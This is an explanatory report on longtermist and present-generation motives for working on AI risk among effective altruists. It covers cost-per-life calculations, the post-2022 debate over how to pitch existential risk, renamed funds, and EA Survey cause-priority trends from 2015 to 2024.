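# Survey evidence on longtermist motives among effective altruists and AI safety workers

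## What is longtermism, and can someone work on AI risk without it?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. In *Defining effective altruism*, William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, divides it into research on how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and a practical project of acting on the findings. Members, who call themselves EAs, have devoted money and careers to providing malaria nets, improving the treatment of farm animals and reducing the danger that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may pose to humanity. Many of the people who work on AI risk used to explain their work by the value of the far future, while many now explain it by the threat to people alive today.

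Cause prioritization means judging which of these problems should get the most money and effort. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, an introduction from an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income, lists typical questions: which threats to humanity are greatest, which charities improve lives most per dollar, and how to weigh animals or future generations against humans alive today. EAs favour problems that others neglect, since an extra person or dollar tends to go further there. *Effective altruism in depth*, on the movement's own website, gives research on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) as an example.

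An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity could recover. A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, reproduced in the EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk*, shows why the difference might matter. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see the biggest gap between peace and the first war, but he put it between the two wars. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only another 80 million, so Parfit's answer makes sense only if the generations who would never be born count for a great deal.

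### Longtermism and strong longtermism

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority today (roughly the definition in *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). Strong longtermism goes further and says that far-future effects are the most important determinant of what we ought to do. MacAskill describes the difference as whether the long-term future is *a* key priority or *the* key priority. He gave the word "longtermism" the stronger meaning when he proposed it in 2017 and weakened it later, so someone who called themselves a longtermist in 2018 may not have meant what the word means now.

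In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) split the strong view further into a claim about which options are best and a claim about which options we ought to choose. The first claim is that in the most important decisions facing people today, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future can start as little as a century from now. The claim compares expected effects, judged on what we know when we decide, and it allows for large near-term benefits.

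People reject longtermism for several reasons, and some of these leave a concern for human survival untouched.

One is a person-affecting view in population ethics, the study of how to value creating new people. On this view, making an existing person's life better or longer is good, but creating an extra happy person has no value, or much less. Extinction is then terrible for the people it kills, but the loss of future generations adds little or nothing to the harm. Some versions count only people who exist now. Others count anyone who will exist whatever we do, so a bomb set to explode in a thousand years still wrongs its victims. On asymmetric versions, future bad lives make an outcome worse but future good lives don't make it better, and someone who held such a view consistently might even see a reason to favor extinction.

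Discounting is another. Someone who discounts gives a benefit less weight the later it comes, and even a small annual rate gives the far future almost no weight. US government agencies use rates between 2% and 7%, partly because money has other uses and partly because people prefer benefits sooner. At 3% a year, a life saved a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a life saved today, and one saved in a thousand years counts for less than a trillionth.

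A third kind of doubt is empirical. Someone can think that future people matter exactly as much as we do and still suspect that nobody can predictably help them. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis, on which the expected effects of an action may fade so fast that the near-term ones dominate. They reply that some states of the world last. Extinction is the clearest example because humanity will not evolve a second time, so changing the chance of extinction has effects that do not fade. Critics also object to relying so heavily on small probabilities of enormous benefits. A survey respondent might therefore reject strong longtermism because they hold a person-affecting view, discount the future, or are pessimistic about prediction.

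### The sum for people alive today

A present-generation reason for reducing AI risk is based only on harm to people alive now or soon. For example, if a project cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive today in expectation (8 billion × 0.000001).

A donor can value the one-in-a-million cut by comparing it with the best alternative. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives average costs per life saved of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for vaccination incentives and $5,500 for malaria nets. At $5,000 per life, a fair if slightly high round figure, saving 8,000 lives through a top charity would cost $40 million. That is the most a donor who cares only about the present generation should pay for the cut. Using GiveWell's (2023) estimate of around $7,500 per life saved by its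 *last* grant, rather than its average one, would raise this limit to $60 million.

The comparison makes extinction work look slightly better than it should, because top charities mostly save small children, who have most of their lives ahead of them, while an average person alive today has perhaps half as many years left.

It is unclear whether anyone could buy a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk for $40 million, because published guesses differ by a factor of a thousand. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or 0.01% a year, and a project that removes a hundredth of one year's risk for $1 billion. That is a one-in-a-million cut at 25 times the $40 million ceiling, or about $125,000 per life. When Lewis allowed the inputs to vary, he got a mean cost of $9,200 per year of life. He judged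 this a good buy by the standards of health spending in rich countries, though clearly worse than the best global health charities.

Greaves and MacAskill estimated, in their view very conservatively, that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert 1% of such catastrophes. They used these figures in an argument about the far future, but the figures can also be used to calculate the cost of saving a present life. The $1 billion would reduce the risk by one in 100,000, which would save 80,000 expected lives at $12,500 each if the catastrophe came while people alive today were still living. A commenter on Lewis's essay put the risk much higher, at a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and got $125 per life.

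All three calculations assume that a billion dollars removes 1% of the risk. Their results differ only because they use different estimates of the risk and different time periods. On the most pessimistic figures, AI safety is forty times as cost-effective as malaria nets, even without counting future people. On the other two sets of figures, it is less cost-effective than nets. Timing also matters if only people now alive count, because most of them will have died before a catastrophe in 2100. The present-generation reason for working on AI safety is therefore strongest for someone who expects dangerous AI soon.

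In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley conclude that the case for preventing catastrophe does not depend on longtermism, because prevention passes the cost-benefit analysis that governments use. They consider a package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They estimate that the package would cost under $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would reduce each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 American lives. US agencies value a life at $7 million or more. Even discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion, and the share that goes to Americans alive today, about $517 billion, is more than the package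 would cost.

Shulman and Thornley are right about governments, but it doesn't follow that an EA without longtermist beliefs should put AI first. In the same example, the package averts at least 5 million expected deaths worldwide, so it costs up to $80,000 per life saved. That is good value for a state such as Britain, which is willing to spend about $1 million to save a life according to Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life*, but poor value for a donor who can save one for $5,000. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would lower the cost to $16,000, still about three times GiveWell's figure. The EA Forum's entry warns against confusing whether a moral view approves of reducing existential risk with whether it ranks that work above everything else.

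### Adding the people who do not exist yet

If future people count as much as present ones, it matters how many there will be. Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number. The most restricted, 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion), is based on humanity staying on Earth for about a million years, with 10 billion lives per century. The middle one is 10¹⁸. In their main estimate, 10²⁴, they give some weight to the settlement of space and to conscious digital minds.

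Even on the restricted estimate, the one-in-a-million cut is now worth 100 million lives, up from 8,000. At $5,000 a life, the most a donor should pay for it rises from $40 million to $500 billion. On the main estimate, the cut is worth 10¹⁸ lives, which makes comparing it with malaria nets almost meaningless.

People who count future lives can also be very pessimistic about AI safety research and still think it the best use of money, whereas people who count only those alive today have to believe that it makes a real difference. A billion dollars given to top charities saves about 200,000 people. To save as many people alive today in expectation, a billion dollars of AI safety work has to lower the chance of extinction by 25 in a million. If 10¹⁴ future lives are counted, a reduction of two in a billion is enough.

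Some doubts undermine the case for working on AI risk with or without longtermism. If nobody can change the odds of a catastrophe, the work does no good, however many lives are at stake. It could also backfire, and the harm would be greater if the future is bigger. For instance, someone might think that most technical safety research makes AI products more useful, which draws in investment and brings the danger closer. That person could put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, care deeply about future generations, and still decline to work on AI safety. Others may accept that the work helps a little in expectation but not want to spend a career on something that will probably make no difference. Neither attitude is strong evidence of whether someone accepts longtermism.

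Longtermism also doesn't settle which cause comes first. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025), the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden grant that future people count equally but question the demography behind Parfit's comparison. Parfit's argument assumes that humanity would recover from any disaster short of extinction. In standard economic models, though, birth rates depend on capital per worker. A war that destroyed half the people and half the capital would leave that ratio, and hence birth rates, unchanged, so the population would permanently remain at half of what it would otherwise have been. Per life saved now, preventing such a war would then do as much for the long run as preventing extinction. Alexandrie and Eden don't claim that the models will hold forever, and it would be odd to rely on them over a million years. But a longtermist who found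 them persuasive could reasonably prioritize something other than preventing extinction.

Some reasons to care about existential risk concern neither future generations nor people alive today. The philosopher Toby Ord lists five reasons in his book *The Precipice*. Two are the future and the present. The other three are a debt to past generations, who handed down a project that we could end; the imprudence of a civilization gambling with its own survival; and the possibility that humans are the only beings in the universe able to understand it. A questionnaire that offers only "future generations" and "people alive today" as answers can't record those three.

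### Four things a survey might measure

A person's view of the far future therefore does not determine their view of AI risk, or vice versa. Surveys can ask about at least four different things, and an answer about one is weak evidence about the others.

The first is what people believe about the far future. The EA Survey, a recurring survey of effective altruists now run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, has asked whether impact on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. That statement (the "long-term-future item") is much closer to strong longtermism than to longtermism.

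Analysts of the EA Survey also label causes "longtermist" or "neartermist", based on which causes' ratings tend to go together. AI risk falls in the first group and global poverty in the second. These labels don't establish why people gave the ratings they did. Someone who rates AI risk highly because they fear dying in an AI catastrophe in 2032 will be counted as supporting a longtermist cause.

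A person's reasons for doing their own work are a separate matter. People take jobs for moral reasons, and may have several at once, but also because the problems are interesting, friends work there or the pay is good. The most informative question is probably whether they would still do the work if the far future did not matter, but few questionnaires include it.

Finally, people's public statements may not show why they work on AI risk, because those who speak for a cause choose the argument they expect their audience to accept. EAs have openly debated which argument that is for AI. A researcher motivated by 10²⁴ future lives can sincerely tell a legislator that AI might kill the legislator's children without revealing that motive.

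### Four explanations and what each predicts

If the public case for AI safety has moved from the far future towards the present, there are four simple accounts of what happened to the motives of people in the field. Perhaps only the rhetoric changed, and they privately care about what they always cared about. Perhaps individuals' motives changed. Perhaps no individual's motives changed, but different people joined and so changed the group's average, which is called a composition effect. Or perhaps most AI safety workers were never moved by longtermism, and the philosophers who made the early public case were not typical of the people who later filled the jobs.

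| Hypothesis | Far-future reasons in anonymous surveys of AI safety workers | The same people, asked again years later | Newcomers beside veterans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rhetoric changed | Common throughout | Same answers | Little difference |
| Individuals' motives changed | Common at first, then rarer | Answers move towards the present | Little difference |
| Different people joined | Common at first, then rarer | Same answers | Newcomers cite the far future less |
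| Most were never moved by longtermism | Rare from the start | Same answers | Rare in both groups |

A single survey can at best distinguish the first account from the last. The middle two predict the same falling average, so distinguishing them requires either repeated answers from the same people or a comparison by date of joining. Departures can distort that comparison, because if convinced longtermists leave, the veterans who remain will look as though they had changed their minds. A survey can also show a false trend if it reaches more highly engaged respondents one year than the next. The EA Survey classes respondents as highly engaged if they rate their own involvement in EA as considerable or high.

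The accounts can also be true together, in different proportions for different groups. Questions about belief would not detect one version of the second account. Someone may have started working on AI safety when they put the risk at 0.1%. On the figures above, the work then looked better than malaria nets only if they counted the far future. If they now put the risk at 10% and expect it within their lifetime, the benefit to people alive today is enough to justify the work. Their motive may well have changed, even though they would answer the long-term-future item the same way as ten years ago.

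## How did people working on AI risk change their public explanation?

In early 2022 "longtermism" was becoming the usual label for EA work on AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Donors could give to the Long-Term Future Fund, and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had a Future Fund with a similar purpose. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of this work, had a Longtermist EA Movement-Building team. MacAskill was about to publish *What We Owe the Future*, his book arguing for longtermism. Newcomers often heard about the moral weight of future generations before hearing why AI might be dangerous.

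### The case for a different pitch

That February, Neel Nanda (2022) urged EAs in *Post 45* to simplify their pitch to "holy shit, x-risk" (short for existential risk). Nanda was an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic. He thought the pitch needed only two claims, that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and that engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was probably 10–20%.

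Nanda also wrote that he did "not really identify as a longtermist". He valued people alive today somewhat more than people in the near future and far more than distant generations, so he believed the pitch he recommended. But he didn't rely on it for day-to-day motivation, which he found easier to get from "intellectual satisfaction and social proof". He liked spending time with EAs partly because they made the work feel high-status.

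Whether Nanda's two thresholds are high enough depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk. If a billion dollars removes 1% of a risk, as the previous section assumed, his threshold for AI implies a cost of $1,250 per present life saved, which is less than it costs to save a life with malaria nets. His threshold for pandemics implies $12,500, which is more. Commenters on his post disagreed about how much a given amount of money would reduce the risk. One supposed that $100 billion would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and another thought it would take less than $10 billion. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, those guesses come to $12,500 and less than $1,250 per life.

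In April the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argued more narrowly, in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, that telling people AI "might kill you and everyone you know" worries them more efficiently than asking them to value their descendants in the year 30,000. He took no position on whether longtermism is true and didn't discuss his own motives. He also thought the choice of philosophy rarely affects practice, because longtermists typically fund projects that aim to prevent a disaster in the next 10 to 30 years.

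Alexander wrote of philosophers, "If they're actually long-termist, and that's what's motivating them, they should say so," but he preferred to talk about existential risk with everyone else. A longtermist who followed this advice would change their public explanation but not their motive.

In July an AI safety researcher, posting under a throwaway name, turned the personal danger into a number. He was a 23-year-old man living in the UK. He combined a published estimate of a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe, if human-level AI arrives, with roughly even odds that it arrives by 2052. This gave him a 3.7% chance of dying from AI within thirty years, against 5.3% from natural causes, so AI accounted for 41% of his risk of dying young. (A commenter noticed that he had included some futures in which he had already died of something else. Correcting this lowers the share a little.)

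He didn't think these numbers justified the work on selfish grounds, because one person barely affects the risk. He also didn't think AI safety was obviously the top cause for someone who counts only present people. He worked on it because he wanted to bring about the best outcomes, and he found it "overwhelmingly sensible from a longtermist perspective". But several other perspectives, including the danger to people alive today, "better feed in to my motivation system". His case would be hard to code in a survey, since the argument he accepted was different from the thought that motivated him.

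In August, a co-founder of the EA group at Microsoft came closest to saying that fear had been the real motive all along. The co-founder agreed with longtermists about which risks matter, but worried about them mainly because "I don't want myself or the people I care about to be harmed". The billions of people alive now were not the main reason, and the trillions of unborn people were not a reason at all. The co-founder suspected that most people who worry about the end of the world have the same motive.

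A reader replied that this makes little sense as a reason to choose a career. If the risk from AI is 10%, the whole field removes a tenth of it, and one person does a ten-thousandth of the field's work, that person lowers the risk by one in a million. This saves thousands of people in expectation but barely improves the person's own chance of survival. Fear may still help people keep going, and another commenter thought it helped some productive alignment researchers.

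Claire Zabel, who led the Open Philanthropy team that tried to bring people into this work, came to the new pitch from longtermism. She wrote a memo for a retreat in July 2022 and published it in June 2023. Many of her colleagues had first accepted EA principles, then arguments about the far future, and only then a focus on existential risk. By 2022, she thought, many of them were in practice mostly concerned about dangerous technology arriving soon. She still wanted to make the future better for sentient beings, but of her focus on such technology she wrote, "I don't think EA or longtermism is a crux for this prioritization anymore." (A crux is a belief that would change the conclusion if it changed.)

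Zabel's "anymore" reflects her view that longtermism used to be more likely to decide the matter, because the risks seemed less likely or further off. Since then AI had advanced, more credible people had made the case for worrying about alignment, and Covid-19 had made engineered pandemics easier to imagine. Her moral views need not have changed. She also gave some evidence against her own proposal, reporting that she knew relatively few people working full-time on these risks who had come in through the existential-risk argument alone, although she added in 2023 that this had been truer a year earlier.

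| Author | Gives a present-generation reason as their own? | Thinks the new pitch would recruit better? | Argues that longtermism is false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda, February 2022 | Yes | Yes | No, but does not really identify with it |
| Alexander, April 2022 | Does not discuss own motives | Yes | No |
| Pseudonymous researcher, July 2022 | Yes, alongside longtermist reasons | Yes | No |
| Microsoft organiser, August 2022 | Yes, chiefly fear for self and loved ones | Yes | No |
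| Zabel, written July 2022 | Says that longtermism no longer decides the matter | Yes, for some people | No |

All five wanted EAs to talk differently. Public explanations would probably have changed after 2022 even if nobody's motives had.

### Objections to the new pitch

In a long reply to Alexander, MacAskill wrote, "I get nervous about any plan that isn't about promoting what we fundamentally believe". He worried that people who learn only the means may drop them when circumstances change. If AI progress slowed and the danger receded, people who had joined out of fear for their lives might leave, whereas longtermists would look for the next best way to help the future. Recruits might also overlook futures in which humanity survives under bad values. And some people might learn how much AI could do for them, decide that the benefits outweigh the risk, and try to speed up its development.

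In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) later took a position much like the last of these. He wants faster AI largely because he expects it to bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. There is no sign that the existential-risk pitch led him to this view, but concern for present people can support either speeding AI up or slowing it down, depending on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

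MacAskill also doubted that the new pitch was more persuasive. He read message tests by Rethink Priorities as showing that the educated public reacted about equally well to longtermism and to existential risk. Of the terms for the danger, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did best, both well ahead of "existential risk". When asked how much governments should prepare for each of about ten risks, respondents put AI last, though MacAskill gave that result little weight. He favoured promoting both ideas and seeing which caught on.

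Eli Lifland objected that, by his rough estimates, work on existential risk is about as cost-effective as work on global health or animal welfare if future people don't count. Someone who accepted only the new pitch would then have no strong reason to choose AI risk over malaria.

In a draft reply to Nanda, another forum writer argued that EAs should say more than "x-risk is high", but thought the draft only about 50% likely to be right. The writer imagined EAs in the early 2010s deciding to tell newcomers only that effective charities are effective. That message would have been true and persuasive, but the movement might have taken much longer to make existential risk a top priority. The writer added that a bare warning might make EAs sound like alarmists. Nanda answered that the risk from AI is important enough without longtermism, which he called "bad marketing and unnecessarily exclusionary".

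Nanda's reply is about recruitment, while MacAskill and the draft's author worried about what recruits would do later if the facts changed. Both sides could be right, since the new pitch might bring in more people, but they might be less likely to keep working on the far future once their own lives seem safe.

### Renamed funds and teams

In November 2023, *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (Barnes, 2023) listed signs that organisations were dropping the word "longtermism". Zabel's team had changed its name from EA Community Growth (Longtermism) to GCR (global catastrophic risks) Capacity Building. The Longtermism Fund, run by Longview Philanthropy and Giving What We Can, had become the Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can had named a new fund Risk and Resilience. Barnes had also noticed the shift in conversation.

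He guessed that concern about public relations explained almost all of the shift. If so, he disliked it, because changing the label "without an underlying change in longtermist motivation" felt somewhat deceptive to him. He also feared that a focus on catastrophes in general would obscure Parfit's distinction between killing 99% of people and killing everyone.

Several people close to the decisions disagreed. Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, replied that the organisation's change of wording "really was not based on PR". It wanted a name that suited donors with different values. Some donors hope to protect future generations, while others think a catastrophe in the next few decades is likely and preventable enough that preventing it is the best way to help people alive today. The organisation would still recommend projects that make sense only to a longtermist. It had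 stopped managing the Longtermism Fund's communications so that it could evaluate Longview's grants more independently. Townsend found longtermism very compelling and was disappointed that the movement was turning away from it.

Giving What We Can's web page supports his account. The organisation changed the title from "Safeguarding the long-term future" to "Reducing global catastrophic risks", and says it did so to reflect the causes and organisations it now recommends. But the argument on the page still relies on the future, so the change does little to hide longtermism from the public. The organisation describes the risks as "largest in scale when we think about how they could affect future generations", and tells readers who give future people less weight that they may be less interested in the area.

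Zabel also wrote to Barnes, "This isn't mostly a PR thing for me", and pointed out that she had drafted her memo in summer 2022. She thought that people doing outreach had often cared about catastrophic risks or AI all along and had kept using the longtermist vocabulary out of habit. She then moved further towards the new term because she expected advanced AI sooner.

FTX, whose founder had been the best-known funder of longtermist projects, collapsed in November 2022. The scandal gave organisations a reason to avoid the word "longtermist". But Nanda, Alexander and Zabel had all made their arguments before the collapse, so the scandal can explain at most why others adopted the idea so quickly.

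David Moss of Rethink Priorities questioned whether the new language was even better publicity. He knew of no study that tested this directly, and his organisation had not designed its earlier message tests to do so. In those tests, "long-term risk" did about as well as "global catastrophic risk", so the results gave no reason to avoid mentioning the long term.

Open Philanthropy has also used more than one label for the same area of work. It wrote of its "longtermist budget" after FTX collapsed, and a page on its focus areas has a "Global Catastrophic Risks" category. A change of label alone is therefore weak evidence about why anyone does the work.

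### What organisations and advocates said in 2025 and 2026

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI). It thought AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years before. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. In its own list of questions and answers, it said the shift was "not at all" a change in values and that its aim was still "doing the most good for others over the long term".

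80,000 Hours thus kept a long-term aim and gave a short-term reason for acting now. Nanda, who had rejected the longtermist label, said publicly in April 2025 that he was still an effective altruist, when others preferred to call themselves "EA adjacent" (Nanda 2025, *Neel Nanda's Quick takes*).

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in summer 2026, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. EA Funds, which had housed it, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds explained that the old fund's identity was closely tied to the people who ran it, and that the new one would have a full-time team and a somewhat different scope. It would support work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where they involve AI. None of this concerns the moral importance of the future, but the pitch to donors did change in one respect. On the new fund's page, EA Funds advises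 people not to donate if they doubt that AI will be transformative or dangerous. It doesn't mention doubts about the value of future people, which Giving What We Can still lists as a reason to give elsewhere.

The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says in *Navigating Transformative AI* that it wants to reduce the risk of global catastrophe, and that AI could bring great prosperity or "endanger human civilization". A longtermist could agree with all of this, and so could someone worried only about the next thirty years.

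In *A personal letter on transformative AI* (2026), which he first sent to family and friends, George Rosenfeld, a deputy director there, described views that "increasingly guide my emotions and decisions and hopes and fears". He wrote about people losing their jobs, billions dying in an engineered pandemic, a few people seizing lasting power, and AI systems escaping human control. He did not appeal to future generations. The letter is good evidence of what frightens him but weaker evidence of what he thinks about the far future, because he was writing for people new to the subject, and Alexander had advised longtermists to leave the philosophy out for such readers.

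People writing mainly for other EAs still gave longtermist reasons. In May 2026, Hutchinson asked in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* why longtermists now worried more about a small group using AI to seize power. She thought one possible cause was that a larger coalition had formed around AI safety, "many of whose values don't extend to the extremely longrun future". On this explanation, these allies find a seizure of power more plausible than extinction, so longtermists have an incentive, perhaps unconscious, to emphasise it.

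MacAskill replied that AI safety is really about "who we want to guide the future". He thought the human species would probably survive losing control to AI, and he estimated a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 would stop life from Earth from ever reaching the stars. The explanation "AI might kill everyone you know" would therefore leave out most of what he thought was at stake. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, likewise aims both to avoid disaster and to achieve "a flourishing future".

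### Why these texts can't stand in for the field

All of these writers volunteered their views. People with strong opinions about longtermism have reason to write a forum post about the best moral argument for AI safety work, but researchers who took a safety job because they liked the problems have little. Some potential critics may also have kept quiet. One commenter, who mostly agreed with Zabel's memo, said that the prospect of losing funding discourages people from disagreeing with EA funders.

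Personal statements can show that some workers hold a particular motive, but not how common it is, because they come only from people who happened to comment. A technical researcher told Barnes, "I work on technical AI safety, and I am not a longtermist", and objected to his assumption that the people doing the work were longtermists talking down to the public. In the discussion of Hutchinson's post, Tobias Häberli of Pivotal, which runs fellowships in AI safety and biodefence, said that his colleagues' motives varied but that weak longtermist arguments were "quite central" to his own work on biodefence.

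Even experienced insiders disagreed about what their colleagues believed, and each was generalising from the people they knew. In the comments on his 2022 post, Nanda, who had run introductory EA courses, suspected that many self-described longtermists privately doubted longtermism and were deferring to what they thought was the consensus. If he was right, the older public explanation had exaggerated how much longtermism motivated people, and the newer one might simply be more accurate. The person he was debating had never met a professional in the field who admitted to deferring on the philosophy, and more often heard people say they were unsure about the risks.

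## How have effective altruists ranked AI risk since 2015?

The EA Survey provides the longest record of which causes EAs put first. In 2015, 37% of respondents chose global poverty as the top priority, and fewer than 10% chose AI risk. By 2024 the two causes were level, with AI slightly ahead on top-priority answers. AI risk began to rise in the rankings years before the 2022 arguments over how to pitch the cause, so the new pitch can't have started the rise.

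### Who answers the survey

The volunteer group .impact, which later became Rethink Charity, ran the early surveys of EAs. Nobody has a list of EAs from which to draw a random sample, so the organisers advertise each survey wherever EAs gather and use the answers of whoever responds. As *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* explains, pollsters know where Americans live, but "It's hard to know who is an EA without asking them first". In 2015 .impact received 2,904 sincere responses and analysed the 2,352 from people who considered themselves EAs.

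.impact also tried to find out how much its recruiting affected the results. It first posted the survey only in the main EA Facebook group, asked members not to share it, and later compared their answers with those of people who arrived by other routes. The Facebook members differed from the later respondents in gender and in how much meat they ate, but .impact could not detect a difference in which cause they put first.

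Later waves of the survey also circulated through EA organisations and blogs. *Please take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) invited responses from anyone engaged with the community, "however loosely", and included a link for sharing the survey.

The EA Survey is more likely to reach highly engaged EAs than others. Rethink Priorities estimated that the 2019 survey reached about 40% of highly engaged EAs and a smaller share of everyone else. It estimated that the whole community had roughly 6,500 active members, of whom about 2,315, or 36%, were highly engaged. But highly engaged people made up 44% of respondents in 2019, 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022. Since they rate AI risk higher than other EAs do, the survey probably overstates how much the average EA prioritizes it.

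In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, men were also more likely than women to call AI the top priority (22.6% vs. 9.3%), while women were more likely to choose climate change (15.7% vs. 7.9%). A survey wave with a higher share of women would therefore show less support for AI even if nobody's views had changed.

### What a rating means

Respondents say how much EAs should prioritize each cause, on a five-point scale:

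1. no resources;
2. some resources, though the cause is not a priority;
3. significant resources, but less than the top priorities;
4. a near-top priority;
5. the top priority.

The answers are opinions about what the movement should do. Someone can give AI a 5 and still work on malaria because they trained as an epidemiologist. People can also rate several causes as the top priority. In 2018 respondents were supposed to choose only one, but 16% chose more.

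The list of causes has changed as well. In 2015 and 2017 it included "environmentalism", which became "climate change" in 2018. The early lists also had a single option for all far-future causes other than AI. In 2018 the organisers replaced it with separate options for biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, so biosecurity has no ratings of its own before then. Some points on the scale were worded slightly differently in 2015 and 2017. There was no survey in 2016 or 2021.

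The published reports don't give the same statistic every year, but enough of them overlap to show the trend.

| Wave | People rating causes | Global poverty | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Up to 2,352 | 37% top priority | At most 9.4% top priority |
| 2017 | About 1,470 | 41% top priority | 16% top priority; about 45% top or near-top |
| 2018 | Up to 2,455 | 65% top or near-top | 31–48% top or near-top |
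| 2019 | Up to 2,033 | 62% top or near-top | 44–49% top or near-top |
| 2022 | About 3,000 | Level with AI on average | Level with poverty on average |
| 2024 | About 1,850 | 30% top priority; about 70% top or near-top | 35% top priority; about 70% top or near-top |

The 2018 and 2019 figures are ranges because the reports for those years give a range for most causes and no separate figure for AI. The 2015 figure for AI is an upper limit. AI ranked below the second most popular cause that year, research on which causes to prioritize, which was the top priority of 9.4% of respondents.

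### Poverty first, 2015 to 2019

Early on, the main change was that fewer EAs dismissed AI. According to McCormick's *EA Survey 2017 Series* (2017), the share who wanted no resources to go to AI fell from about 16% in the 2014 and 2015 surveys to about 6% in 2017. Hurford and Barnett (2017) found a net move towards AI even among 184 people they could match across the 2015 and 2017 surveys.

Support was strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area, where 62.7% of respondents rated AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 44.6% elsewhere. Bay Area respondents made up less than 4% of the sample, so the overall figure was about 45%.

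Poverty led partly because of how the organisers divided up the causes. "Global poverty" covers health, education and economic development, while concern about catastrophes was spread over several options. A commenter on the 2017 results, misled by a graph that mistakenly showed near-top ratings, suggested that AI and the other far-future causes might together have beaten poverty. The corrected counts were 601 top-priority answers for poverty, 237 for AI and 150 for other far-future causes, so poverty would have beaten the other two combined even if no one had chosen both.

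In 2018 the gap was smaller. Rethink Priorities counted everyone who gave top priority to AI, biosecurity, nuclear security or another existential risk, counting each person once. This combined group was much closer in size to the group that gave top priority to poverty, but still smaller.

Rethink Charity tested the effect of the format in its 2019 survey by asking about causes in two ways. On the five-point scale, poverty again received the most top-priority answers. Climate change came second and AI third, reversing their order from the year before, although the difference was small. Respondents then had to pick one cause from global poverty, animal welfare, "meta" work (such as building the movement), the long-term future, and other. The long-term future came first, with 40.8%.

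The forced choice shows that preventing catastrophes was already the most popular broad area in 2019, but not how many people chose it for the sake of future generations. The winning option was called "Long Term Future / Catastrophic and Existential Risk Reduction", which combines a moral view with a kind of disaster. For someone who wanted to stop AI from killing people alive today, the only other suitable choice was "other". Of the people who had rated AI a top priority, 85% picked the winning option, but so did 46% of those who had given top priority to climate change.

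### AI draws level, 2020 to 2024

In 2020 poverty still had the highest average rating. AI and research on cause prioritization came next, with similar ratings. The next full survey ran in November and December 2022, when FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then AI, poverty and biosecurity were almost tied.

Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, calculated how often respondents rated one cause above another, counting a tie as half. The three leading causes, AI, poverty and biosecurity, each scored around 50% against the other two, meaning that none had a clear advantage. Biosecurity beat climate change by about two to one. Half of all respondents called biosecurity a near-top priority, but far fewer put it at the very top than put AI or poverty there.

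Ballan summarized the results of the 2024 survey, published in 2025, for Rethink Priorities in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* About 70% of respondents gave AI a top or near-top rating, and about 70% did the same for global health and poverty. AI was the top priority for 35% and global health for 30%.

AI risk caught up with poverty mostly by gaining support. The share rating it a top or near-top priority was about 45% in 2017 and between 44% and 49% in 2019, so most of the rise to 70% came later. The share for poverty on the same measure went from 65% in 2018 to 62% and then to about 70%, but the share calling it *the* top priority fell from 41% in 2017 to 30% in 2024. Many EAs seem to have kept poverty near the top of their list while ranking something else equal to it or just above it.

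Support for animal welfare also rose. In 2017 it was one of the causes that many respondents thought should get no resources. By 2024, 21% called it the top priority, compared with 15% for biosecurity, although biosecurity still had a higher average rating. Ballan notes that AI and animal welfare are the only two causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the survey first included them.

Climate change fell in priority as AI risk rose. It was the second most common top priority in 2019, but by 2024 its average rating was the lowest on record. EAs disagree about it more than they do about most causes. In 2024, 35% rated it a top or near-top priority, while 38% wanted it to get only some resources or none.

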